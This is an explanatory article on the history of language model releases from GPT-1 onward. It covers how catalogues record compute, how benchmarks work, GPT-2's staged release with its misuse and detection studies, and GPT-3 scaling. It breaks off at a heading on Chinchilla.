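# Language model releases from GPT-1 to GPT-6: what changed with each one, and how their pace affects safety testing

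## What a catalogue of language models records

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. AI laboratories release such models in numbered families: GPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google DeepMind, Llama from Meta, and DeepSeek from the Chinese company of the same name. The GPT family began with GPT-1 in June 2018 and had reached GPT-6.2 by November 2026. A model is released when people outside the laboratory can start to use it. Laboratories and outside evaluators try to find its dangerous abilities before then, and the pace of releases affects how much time they have.

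People usually look up language model releases and their dates in two public catalogues, Wikipedia's list of large language models and the database of the research institute Epoch AI. Most columns in these catalogues record quantities from training, which make little sense without some idea of how a model works.

### How a model works

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next in the text. To write, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

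Most large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of similar layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, so the vector for "it" can reflect the noun it refers to. The feed-forward network then processes each vector on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the current token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

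The adjustable numbers inside these layers are called parameters, and a catalogue lists their count as the model's size. A standard transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, where width is the length of the vectors. The largest GPT-2 had 48 layers and a width of 1,600, which gives 1.47 billion parameters, close to the 1.5 billion that OpenAI announced.

Training sets a model's parameters, starting with pretraining, which is usually the longest stage. The model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and after every batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training covers everything after that, including imitation of written examples, training on human feedback, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program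 can check. Reinforcement learning on such problems turns a model into a reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem in text before it answers.

A dense transformer uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits the feed-forward part of most layers into many small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active per token. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, each of 58 layers has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 others. A router scores how well the token's vector matches a reference vector for each of the 256, selects the best eight, and adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores. Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts.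 DeepSeek countered this by making an expert less likely to be selected after any training step in which it had received too many tokens, and more likely after a step in which it had received too few.

A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count determines how much arithmetic it does per token. Wikipedia's size column gives the total.

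### How the two catalogues are made

Volunteer editors write Wikipedia's list. Its tables, one or more for each year, have columns for name, release date, developer, number of parameters, size of the training text, licence and notes. The tables up to 2024 also have a column for training compute in petaFLOP-days, which the 2025 and 2026 tables omit. (One petaFLOP-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) Where a laboratory released several sizes of a model, the row usually shows the largest. Editors put "Unknown" where they have no figure and occasionally tag a weak reference, but they don't give margins of error.

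According to Epoch AI's *AI Models*, an automated search looks for new models every week, staff add others by hand, and major models should appear within two weeks. To be included, a model must have been trained and have reliable documentation. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* lists further criteria for a "notable" model, such as a training cost above $1 million or more than a million monthly users. *Inclusion* sets the citation threshold at 5,000, but the main database page sets it at 1,000.

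The database has far more columns than Wikipedia's list, including hardware, training time and power draw. Another column records how the public can access each model, with values ranging from unrestricted open weights (parameters that anyone can download) through API access (a connection for other software) to "Unreleased". Many cells are empty. Of the 3,731 models that Epoch AI's *Records* counts, 64% have a parameter count and 38% have a figure for training compute, the total number of operations used in training.

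The catalogue's great advantage is that each record has a label showing how uncertain its estimate is. Epoch AI's *Estimation* defines the labels as 90% confidence intervals: "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31, in either direction. GPT-4's compute is "Speculative" because the estimate rests on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. A speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP would have an interval from 3 × 10²³, roughly what GPT-3 took, to 3 × 10²⁶.

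### Estimating training compute

Laboratories often leave compute out of their announcements, but for a dense model two other columns are enough to estimate it:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Kaplan and colleagues got the 6 by counting operations. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how a change in each parameter would affect the error. This takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more. The count ignores the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. Their formulas give an omission of about 5% for a model of GPT-2's shape reading 1,024 tokens at a time.

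For GPT-3 the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 3,650 petaFLOP-days. Wikipedia's list has 3,640, but this doesn't independently confirm the result, because the listed figure was calculated with the same rule. It comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* uses an unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters, which accounts for the small difference.

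DeepSeek-V3 is a better test. With its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the estimate is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 38,000 petaFLOP-days. The list has 56,000, nearly half as much again. (Anyone who puts in the total of 671 billion parameters gets about 690,000, which is 18 times too high.)

The gap most likely comes from a second method, which multiplies chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and by utilisation, the share of that peak that the training run achieves. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours. Epoch AI takes the peak speed as 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and calculates that the run achieved only about 23% of it, because tokens had to travel constantly between experts on different chips. The listed figure of 56,000 petaFLOP-days would require utilisation of about 32%. Epoch AI estimates that large runs typically achieve 30 to 50%, so an editor who assumed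 a typical value would have got close to the listed figure. This is a guess, because Wikipedia's list does not show how the figure was calculated. Epoch AI prefers the operation count because it requires no assumption about utilisation.

Other rows have different problems. For Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the rule gives 9,700 petaFLOP-days, but the list has 21,000. The note beside it mentions 3.3 million chip-hours, but Epoch AI points out that this total covers the whole Llama 2 family and that the 70-billion model used 1.72 million. Epoch AI estimates 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP from those hours by the hardware method and 8.4 × 10²³ by counting operations, a difference of 9%, which is about as close as such estimates get. The list gives 310 petaFLOP-days of training compute for Meta's OPT, although the size and token count in the same row imply about 2,200. At least one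 of the three numbers must be wrong or refer to something else.

The token column is also ambiguous, because it can mean the text a laboratory collected or the text the model processed. Wikipedia's list gives 168 billion tokens for Google's LaMDA, while *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives 674 billion. LaMDA's training took 1,600, 4,110 or 6,400 petaFLOP-days, depending on the source and column used. GPT-2's corpus held about 10 billion tokens, and a single pass over it would have taken about one petaFLOP-day. The list gives 28 petaFLOP-days, which makes sense only if the model processed the same text many times.

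Such errors hardly affect the long trend, because the listed compute rises from 1 petaFLOP-day for GPT-1 to 440,000 for Llama 3.1, and a factor of two is small by comparison. They matter a good deal near a legal threshold. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The proper estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is a third of that threshold, but an estimate that treats all of its experts as active, when most are idle, comes out at six times the threshold.

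The rule also covers only pretraining. That was nearly all of the training compute for DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours. For DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on V3, Epoch AI estimates that the main round of reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, almost a fifth of the pretraining figure, and warns that one uncertain input could halve this estimate. As laboratories use more compute for reinforcement learning, an estimate based on parameters and tokens covers less of the total.

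When a laboratory publishes neither a model's size nor its hardware, the only remaining way to estimate its compute is from its test scores. Epoch AI fits a curve of test score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the other model's scores. It did this for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *China compute trends*, but considered the results too speculative for the main dataset. The estimates also can't be used to study how compute affects scores, because they are derived from the scores.

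### Measuring what a model can do

Researchers measure a model's ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, because neither size nor compute measures it. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, which tends to happen within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. No single benchmark therefore covers the whole range from GPT-1 to GPT-6.2.

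The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to get round this. It combines 41 benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Overview* describes, by using models that took several of them to work out which tests are harder. The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles the item response theory that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the expected score is

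1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer adjusts all the values together until the predicted scores fit the real ones as closely as possible. If one model has scores on both an old test and a new one, those scores link the two tests, so the index can compare a model tested only on the old one with a model tested only on the new one.

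The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses arbitrary units. Its makers fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at medium effort, at 150, as they explain in a reply under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A score of 150 is therefore 20 points above 130, but calling it 15% better would be meaningless. GPT-5 mini, which scored 142, solved 78% of a set of mock competition problems and 19% of FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark.

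A reader of that announcement objected that the index excluded models from before 2023, which leaves out GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* objects that Epoch AI uses a model's best result on each benchmark, so one published value can mix results from several effort settings. The post also argues against measuring AIs and people on a single scale. That seems right for safety, because a model of middling general ability may still be very good at breaking into computers.

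METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a more tangible unit, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only five minutes. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the time horizon as one of the index's inputs, so when the two rise together, they are not independent evidence.

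### Landmark releases, and what their rows leave out

The table lists sixteen releases. "Closed" means that people can use a model only through hosted services and cannot download it. The compute figure for GPT-4 is a lower bound, because Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists GPT-4 as the first model trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP (about 116,000 petaFLOP-days).

| Release | Date | Laboratory | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (petaFLOP-days) | Access |
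|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 11 June 2018 | OpenAI | 117 million | unknown | 1 | open weights |
| GPT-2 | February 2019; full model November 2019 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | about 10 billion in corpus | 28 | staged, then open weights |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3,640 | closed |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 30 November 2022 | OpenAI | unknown | unknown | unknown | closed |
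| Llama | February 2023 | Meta | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6,300 | approved researchers; weights leaked |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | unknown | unknown | Epoch AI estimate: over 116,000 | closed |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Meta | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 440,000 | open weights |
| o1 | 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | unknown | unknown | unknown | closed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | DeepSeek | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 14.8 trillion | 38,000 by the rule; 56,000 listed | open weights |
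| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | 671 billion (37 billion active) | as DeepSeek-V3, plus reinforcement learning | Epoch AI estimate: about 7,000 on top of DeepSeek-V3 | open weights |
| Claude 4 | 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | unknown | unknown | unknown | closed |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | unknown | unknown | unknown | closed |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | unknown | unknown | unknown | closed |
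| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | unknown | unknown | unknown | closed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, selected users; 13 October, general | Google DeepMind | unknown | unknown | unknown | closed |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | unknown | unknown | unknown | closed |

Wikipedia's list gives the size of every closed GPT, Claude and Gemini model from GPT-4 onwards as "Unknown". Developers who release a model's weights cannot keep its size secret, because anyone who downloads them can count the parameters. Most of the growth in size that the list shows after early 2023 is therefore among downloadable models, up to the 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Closed models may well be larger. The Financial Times has reported industry estimates of about 5 trillion parameters for Claude Fable 5.

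The dates have problems too, although they look like the most reliable column. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected users 13 days before the general launch, and the list uses the earlier date, with the later one in a footnote. DeepSeek published a preview of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 24 April 2026 and the official version on 13 August, but for that model the list uses the later date. GPT-5.6 has a single date, 9 July 2026, although OpenAI at first limited who could use it. In the database, Epoch AI records the date of publication, announcement or release, and enters the 15th when it knows only the month. Anyone who calculates the interval between two releases has to decide which event to count, and a difference of a few days may come from how the catalogue dates releases.

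Version names are a poor guide to what changed in a model, so the number of rows in a catalogue doesn't equal the number of pretraining runs. DeepSeek-R1 uses the same pretrained base as DeepSeek-V3. Composer 2.5, from the coding company Cursor, is Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 with more reinforcement learning. Anthropic, conversely, kept the old name when it released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. Outsiders can often work out which base a model was built on if its weights are open, but for closed models they depend on what the laboratory discloses.

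Some models have no row. Wikipedia's list includes a few that their makers described but never released, such as Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG of 2021. It lists GPT-6.1 but not GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled. A model that a laboratory uses internally but has not announced appears in neither catalogue, even if staff have worked with it for months.

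## GPT-1 and GPT-2: the first pretrained models and a staged release

Until 2018 most programs for language tasks learned from examples that people had labelled by hand, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Labelled examples are scarce and expensive, but plain text is almost unlimited. OpenAI released GPT-1 on 11 June 2018 and showed that a model could learn a great deal from plain text first and then need only a little training on labelled examples. Earlier researchers had trained older kinds of network in this order, but in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues used a transformer, which can draw on text from much further back.

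### GPT-1 and BERT

In pretraining, an algorithm adjusted GPT-1's parameters to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁)

Each u is a token, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can see, and P is the probability it gives to the actual next token. The training text came from BooksCorpus, a collection of over 7,000 unpublished books, including a lot of fantasy and romance. Books were suitable because they contain long stretches of continuous text, whereas another corpus of about the same size had its sentences shuffled. The model had 12 layers and a width of 768. The formula 12 × layers × width² gives 85 million parameters, and most of the other 32 million are in the table that stores a vector for each of about 40,000 tokens.

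OpenAI then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each task. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. OpenAI joined the two sentences with a marker between them and fed the result to the model. A small new layer turned the last token's vector into probabilities for the three labels, and training adjusted the whole model to raise the probability of the correct one. For multiple-choice questions, OpenAI ran the model on the passage and question once with each possible answer and compared the scores. Three passes through the labelled examples were usually enough.

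GPT-1 beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets. Accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short story rose from 77.6% to 86.5%, and accuracy on questions from school English exams rose from 53.3% to 59.0%. Other gains were small, such as 1.5 points on MultiNLI, a large set of sentence pairs. On RTE, a similar test with only 2,490 examples, GPT-1 scored 56.0%, below an older system's 61.7%. When Radford and colleagues trained the same network on the labelled examples without pretraining, its average score fell from 74.7 to 59.9. Their paper doesn't discuss misuse, and OpenAI let anyone download the weights.

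Google's BERT followed in October 2018. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens in a text, hid most of them, and trained the model to fill the gaps from the words on both sides. Seeing both sides helps a model interpret a finished sentence, where a later word often settles the meaning of an earlier one, but it doesn't help a model write, because the later words don't exist yet.

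At the end of 2018, BERT's 340-million-parameter version scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, compared with 72.8 for GPT-1. A fairer comparison is with the 110-million-parameter version, which Google built to match GPT-1 in size. It averaged 79.6 to GPT-1's 75.1 on a slightly reduced set of tests. This version was still trained on four times as much text as GPT-1, but after further experiments Devlin and colleagues attributed most of the gain to the new training method.

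### GPT-2: tasks as text to continue

OpenAI kept the design that could generate text. The GPT-1 team had already found that the model could do some tasks before any fine-tuning. To judge whether a film review was favorable, for instance, they added the word "very" to the end and compared the probabilities the model gave to "positive" and "negative" as the next word. Such methods worked better as pretraining went on.

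GPT-2, announced on 14 February 2019, relied on this entirely. Radford, Wu and colleagues reasoned in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) that the web is full of examples of completed tasks. An article may quote a French sentence and then translate it, so a model that predicts such articles well has to learn some translation. They collected web pages linked in Reddit posts that other users had upvoted, about 8 million documents and 40 GB of text, and trained models of four sizes on them. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-1.

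To get a summary from GPT-2, OpenAI's researchers put "TL;DR:" after an article and let the model continue. To get a translation, they wrote several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French version, then a new English sentence and an equals sign. The model's parameters stayed fixed throughout. OpenAI called this "zero-shot", although the prompts for translation and factual questions contained worked examples.

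The table gives the main results. The scores for reading, summaries and translation measure overlap with a human answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a long passage (LAMBADA) | 63.2% | previous best 59.2% |
| What an ambiguous pronoun refers to (Winograd) | 70.7% | previous best 63.7%; people over 92% |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 55 | people 89; a fine-tuned BERT system close to that |
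| Summaries of news articles | 21.4 | three random sentences from the article 21.0; best system 32.8 |
| French to English | 11.5 | best system trained without paired translations 33.5 |
| English to French | 5 | slightly worse than replacing word by word |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 4.1% | systems that look answers up 30–50% |

GPT-2 did best on tests that resembled its training, setting records on seven of eight datasets that measure text prediction. On other tasks it was often poor, and Radford and colleagues called its zero-shot performance "still far from use-able" in practice. But two of the weak results were promising. Its summaries scored 6.4 points lower without the prompt "TL;DR:", so the model was responding to the instruction. The largest model also answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest, which suggested that an even larger one would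 do better.

The fluency of GPT-2's text worried OpenAI. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported that about half of the samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, but that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

### Nine months in four steps

In the announcement, OpenAI said it feared misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. It therefore published only the smallest model and withheld the three larger models, along with the training code and dataset. It called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

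OpenAI's main report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes the February release as the first step of a staged release. But the February announcement doesn't mention any later steps. MIT Technology Review dates the staged approach to May, when OpenAI revised its position and began releasing larger versions one at a time.

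| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | first version of the report, a template contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | a better detector, the updated report |

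(The original paper gives the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and both sets of numbers are still in use.)

From May, OpenAI also shared the unreleased models with researchers at four institutions: Cornell (persuasion), the Middlebury Institute (extremist propaganda), the University of Texas (detection) and the University of Oregon (bias). The template contract required partners to report to OpenAI every four weeks and to send it any manuscript 30 days before submission. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

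Staged release gave a laboratory some control over the people examining its product. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that testers would not have to fear losing access over unflattering results.

### What OpenAI and its partners measured

OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by watching websites and forums with a history of disinformation or organised hate. Some users discussed misusing the model, but they showed little technical skill, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone was building a tool. Solaiman and colleagues concede that such monitoring would probably miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group.

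To test what a determined extremist could do with GPT-2, the Middlebury researchers fine-tuned four versions of it, one each on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writing. They then had each version continue the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The outputs used the vocabulary of their sources and formed fairly clear ideological clusters. So the model could imitate propaganda, though with occasional lapses. For example, the white supremacist version once produced text calling for the destruction of Christianity. The study didn't test whether the texts would persuade anyone.

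Cornell's Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text. In an early experiment, a person picked out the better samples, and OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In a second experiment, software generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, without human selection, and 200 people per model rated one story each. On a ten-point scale, average credibility was 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. Some readers suspected fake news, but none said that a machine had written the story.

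The difference between the top two credibility scores was not statistically significant, and OpenAI took this as a reason to release the full model. The reasoning is sound but limited, because it rests on comparing each model only with the one already public. Credibility rose more with the 774-million-parameter model, which had been out for about two months when Cornell wrote up these results in October. The models generated all the stories from the first sentence of one article about the seizure of a North Korean ship, so the study provides little evidence about other subjects.

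OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to tell GPT-2's text from human writing. The detector was right about 95% of the time on text from the full model, but even at that accuracy, most of the posts it flags could be human-written if machine-written posts are rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written and the detector errs 5% of the time on both kinds. It will catch 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 human posts, so about five out of six flagged posts will be human-written. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more.

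Detection accuracy also depended on the sampling method, the rule by which software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Some detectors trained on text from one method did no better than chance on text from another. Text from nucleus sampling, which picks only from the most probable tokens, up to a set total probability, was the hardest to classify. Other researchers invented this method after February, during the staged release, and anyone could apply it to the versions OpenAI had already published. A safety result for a downloadable model can therefore go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

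### The dispute over withholding

Many researchers thought the staged release was a mistake. EFF, an American digital rights group, thought it risky to hint at dangers without evidence. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discusses the accusation that the company was seeking publicity, though the writer was impressed by the research. The complaint about publicity has some merit, since Solaiman and colleagues themselves think press coverage prompted the forum discussion of misuse, which had died down by mid-May.

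*OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an open letter in the online magazine The Gradient, asked for the full release of GPT-2. It compared the model to Photoshop, which it said did little harm because everyone knows that photographs can be faked. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, argued that faking had never been so easy and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

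Withholding the weights, training code and dataset also made GPT-2's results harder to check, because outsiders could not reproduce them without training a copy, which only well-funded groups could easily do. OpenAI partly addressed this through sample outputs and partnerships, but the partnership contracts took a long time to negotiate and covered only four institutions.

The developers of Grover, a news-writing model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, had a different argument for openness. They thought the best detector of generated text is the model that generated it, so releasing the generator helps others detect its text. In OpenAI's tests, however, RoBERTa detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of equal size did.

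The most practical objection to withholding GPT-2 was that others could build the same thing, as OpenAI had acknowledged in February. It replied that withholding the model would at least limit who could do so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Some developers held back, including Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, who decided not to publish his copy after talking to other researchers. But later that month two students at Brown University released theirs, which had cost about $50,000 in computing, so a similar model was publicly available six months after OpenAI's announcement. By November other groups had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was completing its staged release to give the field a full test case of the process.

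OpenAI said in November that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is limited evidence that the staged release worked, because the delay may have prevented harm or GPT-2 may never have been good enough to be worth misusing. Nobody ran a comparison that could tell which explanation was right, and most of the monitoring took place before the full model was public.

The staged release was better at producing measurements. All four models shared a design and a training set, so how people used the small ones was a reasonable guide to how they would use the large one. OpenAI knew far more about the credibility and detection of GPT-2's text in November than in February, but it released the full model before the research was finished. In October the Middlebury group was still planning its survey of whether readers could tell real extremist texts from fake ones, and the Oregon bias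 tests were still in development. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Even a staged release may not provide that time. Stability AI tried one with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

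## GPT-3 and the race for size

The four versions of GPT-2 suggested that larger models perform better. In January 2020, two months after OpenAI released the full GPT-2, Kaplan and colleagues published formulas for how much performance improves with size. OpenAI then trained GPT-3, which was over 100 times as large as GPT-2, and other laboratories later trained even larger models.

### Scaling laws

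Kaplan and colleagues measured loss, the average of −log P over a test text, where P is the probability of the actual next token. A lower loss means better prediction. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the tables that store token vectors, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the number and width of the layers, which had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design.

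Size, data and compute mattered a great deal, and in a regular way. For a model with N parameters and plenty of text, the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant fitted to the results. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so each doubling cuts the loss by about 5%, whatever the starting size. The exponent is 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so ten times the compute, used efficiently, cuts the loss by about 11%. Why loss follows a power law is still unclear, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025). Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend ending, but noted that it must flatten eventually because nobody can predict text perfectly.

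A laboratory with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most extra compute into size. With ten times the compute, the model should be about five times as large and train on only about twice as much text. A modest increase in data can keep pace with a large increase in size because loss falls faster with data than with size, although *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this difference makes the advice look odd at first.

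### GPT-3 and few-shot prompting

OpenAI published GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier dense model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* compares it with seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters. Each of the eight trained on 300 billion tokens, 60% of them from a filtered archive of web pages called Common Crawl. The loss stayed close to the power law over another hundredfold increase in compute.

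Some of GPT-2's prompts had contained worked examples, and OpenAI now studied this method systematically under the name "few-shot". A few-shot prompt usually held 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. Suppose someone wants to remove stray symbols from words. A short prompt might look like this:

```
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
b r.i/d!g e = bridge
h!o.r i/z o.n =
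```

The model calculates probabilities for what comes after the last equals sign. Its parameters don't change, but attention brings in information from the earlier lines, where each equals sign is followed by the same word without the symbols. If the model picks up this pattern, "horizon" becomes the most probable continuation. GPT-3 got 8% of such words right from an instruction alone, 45% with one example and 67% with 100. With 100 examples, the 13-billion-parameter version got 27% right and the smallest version got 0.1%.

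OpenAI left open whether a model learns a new task from such a prompt or recognises one from its training. Both probably happen. A model must have learned to translate in training, but it probably learns from the prompt how to restore words broken up with random punctuation, because web pages are unlikely to contain many of them.

The table gives few-shot accuracy in percent for four of the eight sizes.

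| Task | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a long passage (LAMBADA) | 22.0 | 57.0 | 81.3 | 86.4 |
| Factual questions (TriviaQA) | 7.0 | 32.1 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| Analogies from a US college entrance exam (applicants averaged 57) | 30.5 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 65.2 |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 2.0 | 4.5 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 1.4 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
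| Whether one sentence follows from another (ANLI, first round; chance is 33) | 32.1 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 36.8 |
| Reading a word spelled backwards | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Factual knowledge grew steadily with model size, but accuracy at addition rose abruptly. A model with 6.7 billion parameters got 12% of two-digit sums right, and one twice as large got 56%. Memorization can't explain much of GPT-3's arithmetic, because OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions from its test and found only 17. A laboratory could therefore forecast a larger model's loss quite well without knowing which skills it would have. For safety, this is the main limitation of scaling laws, because finding out whether a model has a dangerous skill requires testing the model itself.

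GPT-3 was weak at comparing two pieces of text. It scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, on a test of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI suspected that a model like BERT, which uses the text both before and after each word, would do better. GPT-3 also had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge, and its longer texts sometimes contradicted themselves.

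A bug in OpenAI's filter left parts of some benchmarks in GPT-3's training text. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so OpenAI rescored it on the questions that did not overlap with the training text. Most results barely changed.

OpenAI tested whether people could recognise GPT-3's writing by showing about 80 Americans per model a mixture of real and generated news articles of about 200 words. They judged correctly 76% of the time when the smallest model had written the fakes and 52% of the time when GPT-3 had, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI also monitored forums and found no successful misuse of language models since GPT-2. It thought GPT-3 was still too unreliable for fully automatic disinformation, because even a bot that wrote nonsense only 1% of the time would need a person to check its posts.

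### Larger rivals

*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that several participants in a workshop on GPT-3 expected models to keep improving as they grew much larger. Laboratories evidently agreed, since they went on to announce models larger than GPT-3. Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion parameters) in October 2021. DeepMind followed with Gopher (280 billion) in December, and Google with PaLM (540 billion) in April 2022.

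Much of the effort went into engineering. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) focuses first on how to split such a large model across many chips. Megatron-Turing was three times the size of GPT-3 but was trained on slightly less text, 270 billion tokens, and its gains over GPT-3 were uneven. Without examples in the prompt, it scored 76.6% on LAMBADA, compared with 76.2% for GPT-3, and 78.2% on a set of yes-or-no questions, compared with 60.5%.

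Gopher provides better evidence about size, because DeepMind trained five smaller models on the same 300 billion tokens. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) compared Gopher with the best of these on 152 tasks. Gopher improved on the smaller model's score by more than a quarter on 79 tasks and did not improve on it on 16. On questions from high-school English exams, accuracy rose from 30.6% at 7.1 billion parameters to 71.6% for Gopher. Gains in mathematics and logic were much smaller, and Gopher did worse than a smaller model on high-school mathematics. Rae and colleagues concluded that scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs on some of these tasks.

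PaLM's results suggested that prompts could make up for part of this weakness. The model solved 58% of a set of school word problems when the examples in the prompt showed the intermediate steps.

### Chinchilla and the correction

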